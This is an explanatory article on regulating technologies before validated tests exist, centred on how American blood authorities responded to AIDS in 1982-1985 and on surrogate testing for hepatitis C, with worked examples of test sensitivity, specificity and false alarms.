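# Deploying technologies before validated tests exist: how regulators treat risks that are known but cannot yet be measured

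## What is a risk that is known but cannot yet be measured?

*HIV and the Blood Supply* (1995), an Institute of Medicine study commissioned by the US government, reports that by January 1983 the evidence strongly suggested that donated blood could transmit AIDS, a newly recognised and often fatal disease. Patients still needed blood, but laboratories could not tell which donations carried the disease because nobody had yet identified the virus that caused it.

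A risk is known but cannot yet be measured when regulators learn that something can do serious harm before anyone has a way to test for that harm. They must then decide whether people may start or keep using the technology, and on what terms. The problem is old in blood safety and drug approval, and has come up again with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Much of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from medicine and toxicology, where people have spent decades working out what makes a test trustworthy.

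### Hazard, risk and ambiguity

A hazard is something that can cause harm, whether or not anyone knows how likely the harm is, while risk includes that likelihood. This distinction is standard in chemical safety. The glossary of the *Guidance Document on the Validation and International Acceptance* (2005), a manual from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) on checking new tests of chemicals, defines a hazard as a potential for harm that appears only when exposure is high enough, and a risk as the probability, "or degree of concern", that a defined exposure will do harm. Including "degree of concern" leaves room for cases in which nobody can put a number on the probability.

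Ambiguity is uncertainty in which no one has good grounds for assigning any particular probability. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, trace the idea to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 described events that people can list but cannot assign probabilities to. They give liver damage from a new drug as an example of a much easier problem. Doctors know what a damaged liver looks like and what follows from it. They mainly lack the probability of damage at a given dose, which studies can estimate. Frontier AI is harder, in the paper's view, because nobody can list all the harmful events. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues also point out that medicine took more than a century to build the diagnostic tools, shared terms and reporting systems that make the harms of drugs countable. On that account, whether a harm is measurable depends on what institutions have built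 as well as on the harm itself.

A risk can remain ambiguous even after someone publishes a figure for it. In June 1983 the main American blood organisations put the risk of AIDS from transfusion at about one case per million patients. The Institute of Medicine found that many officials accepted this estimate with little question. HIV eventually infected more than 12,000 transfusion recipients.

### Three ways for a measurement to be missing

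The simplest case is a hazard that no test can detect in a given item. *Prevention of Acquired Immune Deficiency Syndrome (AIDS)*, the US Centers for Disease Control's recommendations of March 1983, describes such a case. Medical histories and physical examinations would miss some infected donors, and no laboratory test could identify them early. The health agencies therefore asked all members of the higher-risk groups not to give blood, knowing that many of them posed little danger. Although officials knew a good deal about groups of donors, they could tell almost nothing about any particular bag of blood. *The effects of the AIDS epidemic* (Petricciani and Epstein, 1988) likewise finds no specific test that could have helped before the virus was discovered in 1983 and 1984.

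A harm can also be too rare or too late to appear in any feasible study. If a treatment injures one patient in 10,000, a trial that treats 1,000 people has about a 90% chance of recording no injuries. Delay is harder to allow for, because its length becomes known only over time. At a meeting in January 1983, the CDC presented data in which signs of AIDS appeared 4 to 17 months after infection. By November 1984, according to the Institute of Medicine, the known intervals between transfusion and diagnosis ran from 4 to 62 months. The earlier range was narrower partly because doctors had been tracking the disease for only about a year and a half when they drew it up. Even a careful one-year safety study would have missed many of the cases.

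In other cases, a measure exists, but nobody has shown that it predicts the harm. At the same January meeting, a CDC scientist, Donald Francis, proposed testing donated blood for an antibody to hepatitis B, a different virus that spreads in similar ways. Blood services call this a "surrogate test", a test for something that tends to accompany the hazard. It showed an 88% correlation with patients who had AIDS, but those people were already ill. The figure doesn't show how many infected donors without symptoms would have tested positive, or how many healthy donors would have. Drug regulators face the same problem when a trial reports a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory or bodily measure used in place of the outcome patients care about.

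Each of these gaps takes different work to close. If there is no detector, scientists have to do laboratory research, which for AIDS meant finding a virus. If the harm is rare or slow to appear, researchers have to observe more people or follow them for more years, which is often possible only if people are allowed to use the product. If a measure is unproven, researchers have to compare its readings with what later happened to the people or items measured. AIDS in the blood supply involved all of these gaps at once, which is one reason the evidence was so hard to act on.

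### What validating a test involves

The OECD defines validation as the process of establishing that a test is reliable and relevant for a specific purpose. A test is reliable if the same written procedure gives the same results over time within one laboratory and across different laboratories. Relevance is the extent to which the test correctly measures or predicts the effect that matters, and within what limits.

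Validating a test generally begins with its developers stating what it measures, why that is relevant to the harm, and how a user should turn a result into a decision. A small preliminary study is used to fix problems in the procedure. Several laboratories then run the test on reference chemicals, whose effects are already known, labeled with codes so that staff cannot anticipate the results. Independent experts review the complete data. Most of these requirements come from a 1996 workshop in Solna, Sweden, and toxicologists still call them the Solna principles.

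In everyday usage, a validated test is one that studies have shown to give repeatable results and to predict the outcome it is supposed to predict, for a stated purpose. The OECD's glossary separates two ideas that this usage combines. A test is *validated* when the studies are complete, and *valid* if it performed well enough in them. The stated purpose matters because a test can suit one use and not another. The OECD notes that certain screening tests can identify active substances but not inactive ones. A negative result from such a test gives little reassurance, so a regulator could properly use the test to raise concern about a chemical but not to clear it. This is why the OECD holds that a test is "never valid in an absolute sense".

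The OECD acknowledges that the scheme has a weak point for new kinds of harm. To learn how well a test predicts, researchers need reference cases in which they already know the answer. Where there are none, or too few, a rigorous assessment of predictive power "may not be possible", and the OECD advises judging the test's relevance on all the available information and reviewing its status periodically. For a serious hazard, the problem is worse than a shortage of data, because the cases of harm that would validate the test are the ones the regulator is trying to prevent.

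Regulators rely on many older toxicity tests because of their long use, even though these tests never went through validation by present-day criteria. Those criteria are now under revision. Slides from the US National Toxicology Program (2023) describe the principles of validation as still universal and valid but the process as behind the state of the art. ESTIV's *Update to OECD Guidance Document 34 on the validation of methods*, a programme note for a 2026 toxicology congress, gives 2027 as the expected date for the new version.

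### Misses and false alarms

Two numbers summarise how well a yes-or-no test performs. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous items that the test flags. Specificity is the share of harmless items that it clears. A harmless item that the test flags as dangerous is a false alarm.

Suppose that 10 items out of 10,000 are dangerous, and that a test has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
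|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | about 500 | about 9,490 | 9,990 |
| All items | about 509 | about 9,491 | 10,000 |

The test catches nine of the ten dangerous items, and yet fewer than 2 in every 100 flagged items are dangerous. The reason is that harmless items are so much more numerous that 5% of them swamps 90% of the dangerous ones. If *p* is the proportion of all items that are dangerous, then

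share of flagged items that are dangerous = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)].

With *p* at 0.001 this comes to about 1.8%. If 1,000 of the 10,000 items were dangerous, the same test would flag 900 of them and 450 harmless ones, so two-thirds of its flags would be correct. Interpreting a positive result therefore requires knowing how common the hazard is, as well as how good the test is. Overall accuracy is a poor guide for the same reason. With *p* at 0.001, this test is right for about 95% of items, but a procedure that cleared every item would be right for 99.9% of them while catching none of the dangerous ones.

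The test is still useful to whoever receives the items. An item that passes has roughly a 1 in 9,500 chance of being dangerous, compared with 1 in 1,000 before testing. But some 500 harmless items fail, and these must be either thrown away or tested again.

This arithmetic applied to blood screening as soon as there was a test for HIV, the virus that causes AIDS. Shortly before the first tests were licensed in March 1985, the American health agencies cautioned in the CDC's *Provisional Public Health Service Inter-Agency Recommendations for Screening Donated Blood and Plasma* that where infection is rare, a high proportion of positive results will be false. They told blood centres to keep every initially positive unit out of use, but to repeat the test before notifying the donor. They also knew that the test, which looked for antibodies, would miss some infections, because researchers had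 found several people who had carried the virus for more than six months without detectable antibody. By mid-June 1985, 155 centres had reported results on more than 1.1 million units, of which 2,831, or 0.25%, were positive on repeated testing, according to the CDC's *Public Health Service Workshop on Human T-Lymphotropic Virus Type III Antibody Testing* (1985).

Before that, no one could have filled in such a table for AIDS. A regulator without a validated test does not know the sensitivity or specificity of any available substitute, and often knows only roughly how common the hazard is.

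### Two errors and five options

A regulator in this position can err by allowing a technology that injures its users or by withholding one that would have helped people. More than half of the 16,000 Americans with haemophilia contracted HIV, largely from clotting products made from the pooled plasma of thousands of donors. But the Institute of Medicine accepted that restricting or abandoning blood products could also have increased deaths and illness. A cautious screening test can cause similar harm, because each false alarm removes a usable unit from the supply.

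The blood case suggests that officials do not always fear the first error more, even though its victims are easier to identify. The Institute of Medicine concluded that doctors and the National Hemophilia Foundation, the patients' organisation, gave too much weight to the well-established benefits of clotting concentrate and too little to a danger that was still uncertain. Recent experience also mattered. In 1976 the federal government set out to vaccinate every American against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and some people died of complications that doctors attributed to the vaccine. The episode seems to have left the CDC less sure of itself and other health agencies more sceptical of its warnings. It is hard to classify because the campaign was an overcautious response to influenza, but the injuries came from deploying a vaccine.

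Between the two errors a regulator has, broadly, five options:

- Forbid the technology, with no particular finding that would reopen the question.
- Hold it until a validated test exists, and then let the test decide.
- Restrict its use to certain people or purposes, such as patients whose alternatives are worse. Staged release belongs here: a limited group gets the technology first, and access widens as evidence comes in.
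- Permit it with conditions, such as warnings, monitoring or a duty to run a further trial. Conditional approval of a medicine, where permission to sell depends on duties still to be met, takes this form.
- Permit it, with no duties tied to the hazard.

Banning a technology or holding it back keeps the harm from deployment low but accepts whatever harm comes from not having it. Permitting it without restrictions or conditions reverses that tradeoff. Restrictions and conditions aim for something in between, and they work only if the regulator knows roughly where the danger is concentrated or can notice harm early enough to change course.

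The longer a test takes to arrive, the more is lost by holding a product back until then. For AIDS, the first licensed test came 26 months after the January 1983 meeting, and nobody at the meeting could have known how long the wait would be, because the virus was still unidentified. Where the harm is rare or slow to appear, a hold may never end, because the observations needed to measure the risk come from people using the product.

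## What did American blood authorities do about AIDS before there was a test?

Several organisations shared responsibility for the American blood supply in the early 1980s. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licensed blood collectors and the makers of blood products, and the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) watched for outbreaks and issued warnings. Nonprofit blood banks, including those of the American Red Cross, collected whole blood from volunteers for transfusion. Commercial companies bought plasma, the liquid part of blood, from paid donors and pooled it to make clotting concentrate for people with haemophilia.

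The CDC reported the first cases in haemophiliacs in July 1982, and the FDA licensed the first HIV antibody tests in March 1985. In the 32 months between, these organisations had to decide several times what to do without a test. More than 12,000 transfusion recipients contracted HIV, as did between 8,000 and 10,000 haemophiliacs, according to the Hemophilia Federation of America.

### The first cases and the Atlanta meeting

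On 16 July 1982 the CDC reported that three men with haemophilia had a type of pneumonia that normally attacks only people with badly weakened immunity. At an FDA meeting the same day, CDC staff noted that more than 90% of people in each affected group had signs of hepatitis infection. By 10 December all three men had died, and the CDC had confirmed four more cases among haemophiliacs. It also described an infant in San Francisco who had received blood from 19 donors, one of whom later developed AIDS. If the transfusion was the source, a donor had passed on the disease while still seeming well.

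One manufacturer, Alpha Therapeutic, acted within days. From 17 December it refused plasma from donors who said they had been in Haiti or had injected drugs, and from men who said they had had sex with men.

The CDC sought agreement from the rest of the field at a meeting of more than 200 people in Atlanta on 4 January 1983. Its scientists proposed that blood banks ask male donors whether they had ever had sex with a man, and that they test every donation for the hepatitis B core antibody, which the immune system makes after a hepatitis B infection. According to the Institute of Medicine, Donald Francis of the CDC also tried to settle in advance on a date or a number of transfusion cases at which the FDA's advisers would agree to act. The participants agreed to none of this. Representatives of gay organisations regarded excluding gay men as discrimination. Blood banks thought the question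 would insult volunteers and expected some men to lie. Others doubted that blood transmitted AIDS at all, and the FDA's representatives wanted more research first.

Some of the resistance was to the CDC itself. In an internal memo in late January, an American Red Cross official wrote that the agency "increasingly needs a major epidemic to justify its existence". The Institute of Medicine considered mistrust and rivalry between the CDC and the FDA by far the most important organisational reason for the caution of the next two years.

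On 13 January 1983 the main blood bank organisations issued a joint statement. They recommended asking donors about early symptoms of AIDS and contact with AIDS patients, but called questions about sexual preference inappropriate. The plasma companies went further, and by early that year each was asking members of the high-risk groups to identify themselves and not to donate. The Institute of Medicine suggests that the companies did not want their products to look less safe than Alpha's and feared lawsuits, though laws in most states shielded blood suppliers from some claims.

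### The recommendations of March 1983 and the July recall decision

The Public Health Service, which included the CDC and the FDA, issued its first official recommendations on 4 March. It asked people at increased risk not to donate and called for studies of screening methods. It did not recommend a substitute test or direct questions about sexual behaviour.

Three weeks later the FDA wrote to blood banks, plasma centres and manufacturers. It told them to educate donors, train staff to recognise early signs of AIDS, and quarantine and discard anything from a donor with known or suspected AIDS. Plasma centres also had to record donors' weight and examine them for swollen lymph nodes. When the plasma trade association asked why blood banks did not have to do the same, the FDA official responsible replied only that stricter demands might reduce the supply of whole blood.

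The Institute of Medicine found two faults in these letters. They did not make clear whether the FDA was giving orders or advice, and they gave no instructions about blood and plasma already in storage, much of which had come from unscreened donors. One option was a staged recall, withdrawing old stock as screened stock arrived. The Institute's committee was puzzled to find no evidence that officials had considered it.

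In the summer, the main question became when to recall clotting concentrate. In May one manufacturer had withdrawn a batch after learning that a donor to the batch had developed AIDS. The medical council of the National Hemophilia Foundation wanted recalls to be automatic whenever a donor had or probably had AIDS. On 19 July the FDA put the matter to its Blood Products Advisory Committee, whose members included representatives of blood banks and plasma companies.

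Michael Rodell, who spoke for four manufacturers, presented a worst case. A frequent donor might have contributed to 50 plasma pools in a year, and recalling everything made from them would remove between 25 million and 250 million units of concentrate. The industry produced about 800 million units a year, so he concluded that three or four such donors could eliminate the supply. That is true only at the top of his range. If each recall removed 25 million units, it would take 32 donors. The minutes contain no estimate of how often the worst case might occur, and the FDA lacked the capacity to produce one.

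The committee advised against automatic recall, and the FDA agreed to decide case by case, based on how certain the donor's diagnosis was, when the symptoms had appeared and how much product a recall would remove. The Institute of Medicine called this middle course defensible but found the criteria too vague for companies to apply. The policy also left out cryoprecipitate, an older clotting product that blood banks made from single donations and could keep frozen for up to a year. Destroying stored units from donors who later developed AIDS would have cost very little.

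### The December committee and the wait for a direct test

By the end of 1983 Dennis Donohue, who directed the FDA's blood division, wanted plasma companies to test routinely for the core antibody. He thought this would identify 90% of potentially infectious donors at fairly low cost. The advisory committee discussed the proposal on 15 and 16 December, and industry representatives suggested that a task force study the details for three months. Donohue had reservations but agreed.

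An internal memo from one of the manufacturers, Cutter Biological, recorded that the companies had agreed on this proposal the evening before, and that its general purpose was "a delaying tactic". Cutter's executives nevertheless expected the test to become compulsory, and recommended that the company introduce it as quickly as possible, without telling competitors, to gain a market advantage.

The task force reported in March 1984, divided over the test. The majority opposed it because it was not specific enough for AIDS. The minority favoured it partly because they thought blood collectors had a duty to do whatever they could, and partly because it might also reduce a form of hepatitis that had no test.

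In April 1984 scientists at the National Cancer Institute reported that they had isolated the AIDS virus and could grow it in quantity, so a direct test seemed close. Blood and plasma collectors added no national screening measures during the eleven months they waited for it. The FDA had approved a heat treatment for clotting concentrate in March 1983, chiefly to protect against hepatitis B. In October 1984 the CDC announced laboratory evidence that heating the concentrate also inactivated the AIDS virus, but the FDA did not require manufacturers to recall and destroy all untreated concentrate until 1989.

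### Where "one in a million" came from

In June 1983 the blood bank organisations estimated that there was one case of AIDS per million patients transfused, which is roughly the rate you get by counting patients who had fallen ill. By January 1984 the CDC knew of 31 people with AIDS whose only known risk was a transfusion received between April 1978 and May 1983. If about four million Americans a year received blood, as they did in the early 1990s, some 20 million received it in that period, so there were about 1.5 diagnosed cases per million.

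This calculation gives the share of patients already diagnosed with AIDS, but the danger to a patient was infection with HIV. The virus typically causes no symptoms for years (about five, according to the Institute of Medicine), so during a growing epidemic most infected people caught it recently and are still well. Suppose the total number infected doubles every year and everyone falls ill exactly five years after infection. The people ill today were infected at least five years ago, when the total was 1/32 of today's (2⁵ = 32). A count of patients would therefore find only one infected person in 32.

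The gap widens when cases grow faster, and reported AIDS cases of all kinds were doubling about every six months, from 593 in September 1982 to 1,200 in March 1983 and 2,259 that September. By the same rough calculation as before, the 12,000 infections among transfusion recipients work out to about 1 for every 2,300 patients transfused between 1978 and early 1985, which is more than 400 times the published estimate.

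Nobody could have calculated the true figure in June 1983, but officials had good reason to think theirs was too low. The infant in San Francisco had apparently received blood from a donor without symptoms. The Public Health Service had noted in its March recommendations that people might transmit AIDS before becoming ill, and that such people might considerably outnumber the known cases. Many decision-makers assumed an incubation period of about one year, or three at most. Most people in the field also thought AIDS spread much like hepatitis B, which would have led them to expect widespread infection among users of pooled concentrate.

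The blood banks nevertheless kept their estimate of the risk throughout 1983. In August Joseph Bove, who chaired the FDA's advisory committee and a committee of the American Association of Blood Banks, told Congress that the risk was probably below one per million. In January he had told the association that he had little doubt more transfusion cases would appear. The Institute of Medicine concluded that blood bank officials chose a rate low enough to justify their reluctance to do more. This is an inference about motive, and the method of counting is enough to explain the original figure. Motive better explains why the blood banks kept using it, because the organisations that estimated the risk would also have to pay for reducing it and recruit replacement donors. The CDC published no competing figure, and the FDA did not check the blood banks' estimate.

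### The dispute over the core antibody

Supporters of using the hepatitis B core antibody as a substitute test argued that people exposed to HIV had often been exposed to hepatitis B as well. The test's value depended on how many harmless donations it would flag, how common infection was among donors, and how sensitive it was, which was the subject of most of the argument.

CDC scientists predicted that testing donors for past hepatitis B infection would detect 90% of those with AIDS. Their data came from homosexual men with AIDS who attended a clinic for sexually transmitted diseases, a group likely to have had hepatitis B whether or not they had AIDS. The Institute of Medicine looked for an account written between 1982 and 1984 that gave the size of the study group, the laboratory method or a table of results, but found none.

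Opponents cited studies that implied a sensitivity of only 25% to 40%, which was too low. The studies had measured how often the antibody appeared in groups at higher risk, such as donors who had marked their own blood for research only, or residents of San Francisco neighbourhoods where many homosexual men lived. Most people in those groups did not have HIV, so the antibody was bound to be less common in them than among infected donors.

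The important figure was the share of people who had given infected blood who had the antibody. According to the Institute of Medicine, the CDC traced donors whose blood had led to AIDS in a recipient and reported in early 1985 that 62% of them had it. The figure is difficult to check because the paper the Institute cites for it is about heat treatment. It also came too late to be much use, since direct HIV tests were only months away.

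About 6% of donors tested positive for the core antibody in both San Francisco and New York, so screening a million donations would mean discarding about 60,000. The table shows how many infected donations the test would catch at each claimed sensitivity. The two infection rates are assumptions, one for an area with few infections and one for an area with very many.

| Sensitivity | Caught if 1 donor in 10,000 is infected | Units discarded for each one caught | Caught if 1 donor in 100 is infected | Units discarded for each one caught |
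|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25 | 2,400 | 2,500 | 24 |
| 40% | 40 | 1,500 | 4,000 | 15 |
| 62% | 62 | about 970 | 6,200 | about 10 |
| 90% | 90 | about 670 | 9,000 | about 7 |

At the lower infection rate, a million donations include 100 infected ones. At 62% sensitivity, the test catches 62 of them, so the 60,000 discarded units come to about 970 for each infected donation caught. At the higher rate, 10,000 donations are infected and the test catches 6,200, so the ratio falls to about 10. The two sides argued mainly about sensitivity, though moving from the most pessimistic claim about it to the most optimistic changes the ratio less than fourfold. The difference in infection rates changes it a hundredfold.

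The financial cost varies in the same way. Estimates ran from $2.50 a test for plasma collectors to $12 a donation for whole blood, so a million tests would cost between $2.5 million and $12 million, before the expense of replacing discarded blood. If 1 donor in 10,000 is infected, catching each infected donation costs about $40,000 to $190,000. If 1 in 100 is infected, it costs about $400 to $1,900.

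A single national policy therefore suited few places. Requiring surrogate testing everywhere would have made blood banks in lightly affected areas discard hundreds of units for each infected one, while the lack of any requirement left the worst-hit cities without a measure that might have been worthwhile there. Nobody could measure local infection rates before the HIV test existed, but officials could have ranked cities by the AIDS cases reported to the CDC, which first clustered in New York, Los Angeles and San Francisco. The Institute of Medicine believed that the evidence pointed to regional differences in the usefulness of surrogate testing, and found no sign that anyone had examined them systematically.

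Opponents raised objections that the table leaves out. The antibody was more common among Asian, African and Mexican Americans, so testing would have excluded many donors from groups whose rarer blood types patients needed. Plasma companies would have lost antibodies they used to make protective products such as gamma globulin. Staff would have had trouble explaining to rejected donors what a positive result meant. Some blood bankers feared that testing would attract people who wanted to know whether they had AIDS, and so bring in more infected blood than it removed.

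### What one blood bank did on its own

On 1 July 1983, without waiting for a national decision, Stanford University's blood bank became the first in America to screen donations with a substitute test for AIDS. Researchers had found that AIDS patients had an unusually low ratio of CD4 to CD8 cells, two kinds of white blood cell, so Stanford discarded any donation with a ratio of 0.85 or less.

By June 1985 Stanford had screened 33,831 donations and discarded 586, or 1.7%. Staff had kept serum from the discarded units, and when an HIV test became available they found that about 11 of them (1.9%) were infected. Blood banks usually divide a donation into red cells, platelets and plasma for three different patients, so the screening may have spared about 33 people from HIV. The HIV test might have detected some of these units anyway, since the screening continued for a few months after the test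 became available in March 1985.

Stanford discarded about 53 units for each infected one it found. At most plausible infection rates, screening for the core antibody would have discarded more for each infected one. The comparison is limited because Stanford's published results cover only the discarded donations, so the sensitivity of its test is unknown. Stanford found 11 infected units among 33,831, so the infection rate was at least about 1 in 3,000. At that minimum rate, blood banks using the core antibody, with 62% sensitivity, would have discarded about 290 units for each infected one they found.

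Stanford was already doing immunological research, but few other blood banks could have quickly adopted its cell counts, which required costly equipment and manual work. In San Francisco, the Irwin Memorial Blood Bank tried the core antibody test in 1983 and saw no clear benefit, but adopted it in May 1984 to calm patients' fears.

The Greater New York Blood Program used a cheaper method, giving donors a confidential way to mark their blood as unsuitable for transfusion, and 1.4% did so. About 12% of the blood they withheld carried the hepatitis B core antibody, twice the proportion in the blood donors released, which suggests that donors knew something about their own risk. Local programmes like this one were in effect trials of the measures that national bodies were rejecting, and the Institute of Medicine considered the failure to learn from them a missed opportunity.

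### Rules for the next unknown infection

In 1995 the Institute of Medicine concluded that blood bank officials and federal authorities "consistently chose the least aggressive option that was justifiable". It found no evidence that they had acted inconsistently with their responsibilities, but thought they had taken the course least risky for themselves, which gave recipients of blood only minimal protection. It judged that the authorities could reasonably have required both direct questions to donors and core-antibody testing in January 1983.

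Much of the Institute of Medicine's advice concerns how to act before the facts are in. It recommends that the FDA encourage partial measures that carry little risk of harm, and require them where necessary, instead of waiting for a complete solution. It also recommends that the FDA periodically revisit decisions made under uncertainty. Its example is the questions about sexual behaviour. Blood banks had feared that such questions would offend regular donors and provoke some men into giving blood out of spite. Some centres eventually asked them, and the fears proved groundless. The FDA could have learned this much sooner if it had followed the early attempts.

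The Institute's committee also wanted officials to agree in advance on triggers, events that would oblige them to take a specified step. The response would be stronger for larger risks and better evidence, and some triggers would require only a review. The last column below shows how four of the triggers apply to the events of 1982 and 1983.

| Trigger | Response | Occasion in the AIDS case |
|---|---|---|
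| Epidemiologists identify a high-risk group of donors | Defer those donors and keep their blood separate | The CDC's reports of 1982 |
| One company tightens donor screening | Others match it or account for not doing so | Alpha Therapeutic, December 1982 |
| A partly effective, low-risk test is available | Use it unless something better is certain to replace it before it does any good | The core antibody, January 1983 |
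| A new test or treatment makes a product safer | Withdraw older stock, in stages if a shortage threatens | Heat-treated concentrate, 1983 |

A trigger is appealing because people set it before they know whom it will inconvenience. Francis had asked for something similar in Atlanta when he tried to get agreement in advance on how many cases would prompt action, but by then everyone in the room knew what they would lose if the number was low.

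The last major recommendation was to separate the people who assess a risk from those who manage it. The CDC would estimate the danger, and the FDA would decide what to do about it. To disregard a CDC warning, an agency would need evidence of the same standard as the CDC's. The FDA also needed analysts who could check the industry's claims, and an advisory committee with a better balance between industry and independent members. In 1983, this separation might have produced a second estimate to compare with the figure of one in a million, though it could not have supplied the missing data.

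### Hindsight, shortages and infections before 1983

The Institute's committee judged these decisions knowing what had happened by 1985, and acknowledged that it risked unfairly blaming people who had not known. Its criticism is strongest where someone at the time was already doing what it recommends. Alpha was questioning donors in December 1982. At the Atlanta meeting Oscar Ratnoff, a prominent haemophilia specialist, said there was already enough information to replace concentrate with cryoprecipitate. Jane Desforges, an associate editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, warned about pooled concentrate in the journal on 13 January 1983, according to CancerNetwork's *Securing International Blood Supply Against HIV*. The next day the National Hemophilia Foundation's medical council recommended cryoprecipitate for children under four, newly diagnosed patients and people with mild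 haemophilia.

The Institute of Medicine's verdict on core-antibody testing is harder to defend, because the Institute describes the evidence of 1983 as inadequate or unpublished. Early in 1984 the CDC's own working group concluded that the test would exclude far more donors than were likely to have AIDS, and that its main benefit would be to reassure patients and doctors. A test that removes 6% of donations also does not fit easily under a rule about measures with little risk of harm. Requiring a trial in the worst-hit cities, with published results, would have been easier to justify in January 1983 than a national mandate.

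The fear of shortages was reasonable, since blood bank doctors expected the test to exclude more than 5% of volunteers and up to 20% of commercial donors. But blood banks introduced the same test, along with another, in 1986 and 1987 to screen for what turned out to be hepatitis C, which suggests they could bear losses on this scale when they chose to. A shortage of clotting concentrate would have been more serious, because some patients depended on it and the alternatives were less convenient and less effective. Even so, officials treated a shortage as intolerable without comparing it with the harm from infection. The Institute of Medicine thought a phased withdrawal might have avoided a shortage and still reduced the number of haemophiliacs infected.

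Donor screening could never have done as much for haemophiliacs as for people who received a few transfusions. Manufacturers made a batch of concentrate from the plasma of anywhere between 1,000 and 20,000 or more donors. If a proportion *p* of donors is infected and a batch draws on *n* of them, then

chance that the batch is free of infection = (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 1 donor in 10,000 is infected and each batch draws on 20,000 donors, about 14% of batches will be uncontaminated. A test that excludes 62% of infected donors raises this to about 47%, but a patient who used ten such batches would still almost certainly receive at least one contaminated batch. The same test would cut a transfusion patient's risk by 62%. Patients with severe haemophilia needed a different product, smaller pools or heat treatment. The Institute of Medicine judged that manufacturers might have developed heat treatment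 to prevent hepatitis before 1980, when AIDS was still unknown, and that this would have prevented many cases of AIDS.

How much the authorities could still have prevented in 1983 depends on how many haemophiliacs already had the virus. Those who fell ill in 1982 had contracted it earlier, and because infected people go a long time without symptoms, many others must already have had it too. In December 1982 the CDC reported that at least 30% of haemophiliacs had abnormal immune tests, but some of those results may not have been due to HIV, since some scientists thought that concentrate might itself suppress the immune system. The Institute of Medicine found that large numbers of haemophiliacs contracted HIV between July 1983 and 1985. These findings don't establish how many were infected before or after July 1983, but they do show that the recall decision that month mattered and that the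 choices made in 1983 don't account for the whole toll.

### The Canadian inquiry

Canada held a public inquiry into its blood system, led by a judge, Horace Krever, who reported in 1997. Canada had responded more slowly than the United States, and the Canadian Red Cross was not testing all donations for HIV until November 1985, eight months after the first tests were licensed in the United States. Like the American committee, Krever criticised his country's regulator for depending too heavily on the organisations it regulated. He also described, mainly from documents, how seven other countries had responded, but he did not set out to judge their performance, so we cannot tell from his report whether the Americans did comparatively well.

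Both inquiries favoured partial measures where no complete one exists, but they differed on how much evidence should come first. Krever held that officials should not wait for proof that blood carries a disease, and that the graver the possible harm, the less evidence they should require. The American committee wanted the response to depend on the quality of the evidence as well as the size of the risk, so that a weakly supported warning would usually lead to a modest step. In January 1983 either approach would have supported questioning donors and using cryoprecipitate for patients who could manage with it. The two approaches could lead to different decisions about an expensive measure with doubtful benefits, such as core-antibody testing in areas with few infections, because Krever's gives more weight to the fact that AIDS killed most people who developed it.

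## What was done about other blood infections that had no test?

Blood services knew about several other infections before they could test for them, and did not always respond as they had to AIDS. American blood banks adopted two substitute tests for hepatitis C while Britain debated whether to study them. Governments took costly steps against variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), the human form of mad cow disease, before anyone had shown that blood could transmit it. For West Nile virus and Zika, the United States screened its national supply with tests that the FDA had not yet licensed.

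### Two substitute tests for hepatitis C

By the late 1970s laboratories could test for hepatitis A and B, but some patients still developed hepatitis after transfusions, which doctors called non-A, non-B hepatitis. The first symptoms were usually mild and few patients turned yellow, so doctors missed most cases. But according to *The Report* (2024) of Britain's Infected Blood Inquiry, it was clear by 1979 that the disease could persist and lead to scarring of the liver (cirrhosis). In 1988 scientists identified the virus behind most non-A, non-B hepatitis, now known as hepatitis C.

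Researchers had two candidates for a substitute test. One was alanine aminotransferase (ALT), an enzyme that damaged liver cells release into the blood. The other was the hepatitis B core antibody, which was considered for much the same reason that the CDC later proposed it for AIDS.

In April 1981 an American group reported on 1,513 transfusion patients followed between 1974 and 1979. About 10% developed non-A, non-B hepatitis. The researchers estimated that discarding the 3% of units with the highest ALT would have prevented about 40% of these cases.

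A smaller study from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), *Donor Transaminase and Recipient Hepatitis* (1981), gives enough figures to show how such an estimate works. Of 283 heart surgery patients, 52 had received at least one unit with high ALT, and 15 of them (29%) developed hepatitis, compared with 21 (9%) of the other 231. At the lower rate, about 5 of the 52 would have fallen ill instead of 15. That is 10 fewer cases out of 36, close to the 29% reduction the researchers predicted. Excluding the high-ALT units would have meant discarding 1.6% of donated units.

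Patients who receive more blood are more likely to get a high-ALT unit and also more likely to catch hepatitis from some other unit, so this comparison could exaggerate the benefit. But the difference remained when the researchers counted cases per 1,000 units of blood, with 20.7 for patients who had received high-ALT blood and 7.8 for the rest. They were still cautious, because the test would miss most hepatitis and 72% of the donors with high ALT had no link to any case. They asked whether a randomised trial should come first.

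American policy changed in 1986, mainly because doctors had come to see the disease as more serious. Early that year two leading researchers, Jules Dienstag and Harvey Alter, wrote that both tests had low sensitivity and specificity. They still favoured using them until something better arrived, because evidence was growing that chronic infection led to cirrhosis in 10% to 20% of cases. In *Antibody to Hepatitis B Core Antigen as a Paradoxical Marker* (1986), Koziol and colleagues estimated that core-antibody testing might have prevented 43% of the cases they had studied, but would have excluded 4% of donors. They also projected, more conservatively, that if 5% of about three million recipients nationwide developed the disease each year, preventing a third of cases would spare 50,000 people hepatitis and 2,500 of them cirrhosis.

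The FDA's advisers recommended both tests, ALT and core-antibody, in February 1986. The American Association of Blood Banks required testing for accreditation from 30 November, according to *Surrogate Testing for Non-A, Non-B Hepatitis* (1987), a letter to *The Lancet* from doctors at the North London Blood Transfusion Centre. The association then put off the core-antibody test because of false positives. At the trauma centre studied in *Safety of the blood supply* (Morris, Wilcox and colleagues, 1994), ALT testing began in October 1986 and core-antibody testing in January 1987.

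### Britain waits for its own evidence

The London doctors asked whether the rest of the world would now have to follow, and called for a national study first. British sceptics argued that hepatitis B was less common in Britain, so the core antibody might be a poorer guide there. They also pointed out that obesity and drinking raise ALT, and researchers in Edinburgh thought these might explain 82% of their abnormal results. Nobody had yet shown in a trial that discarding the flagged units reduced hepatitis.

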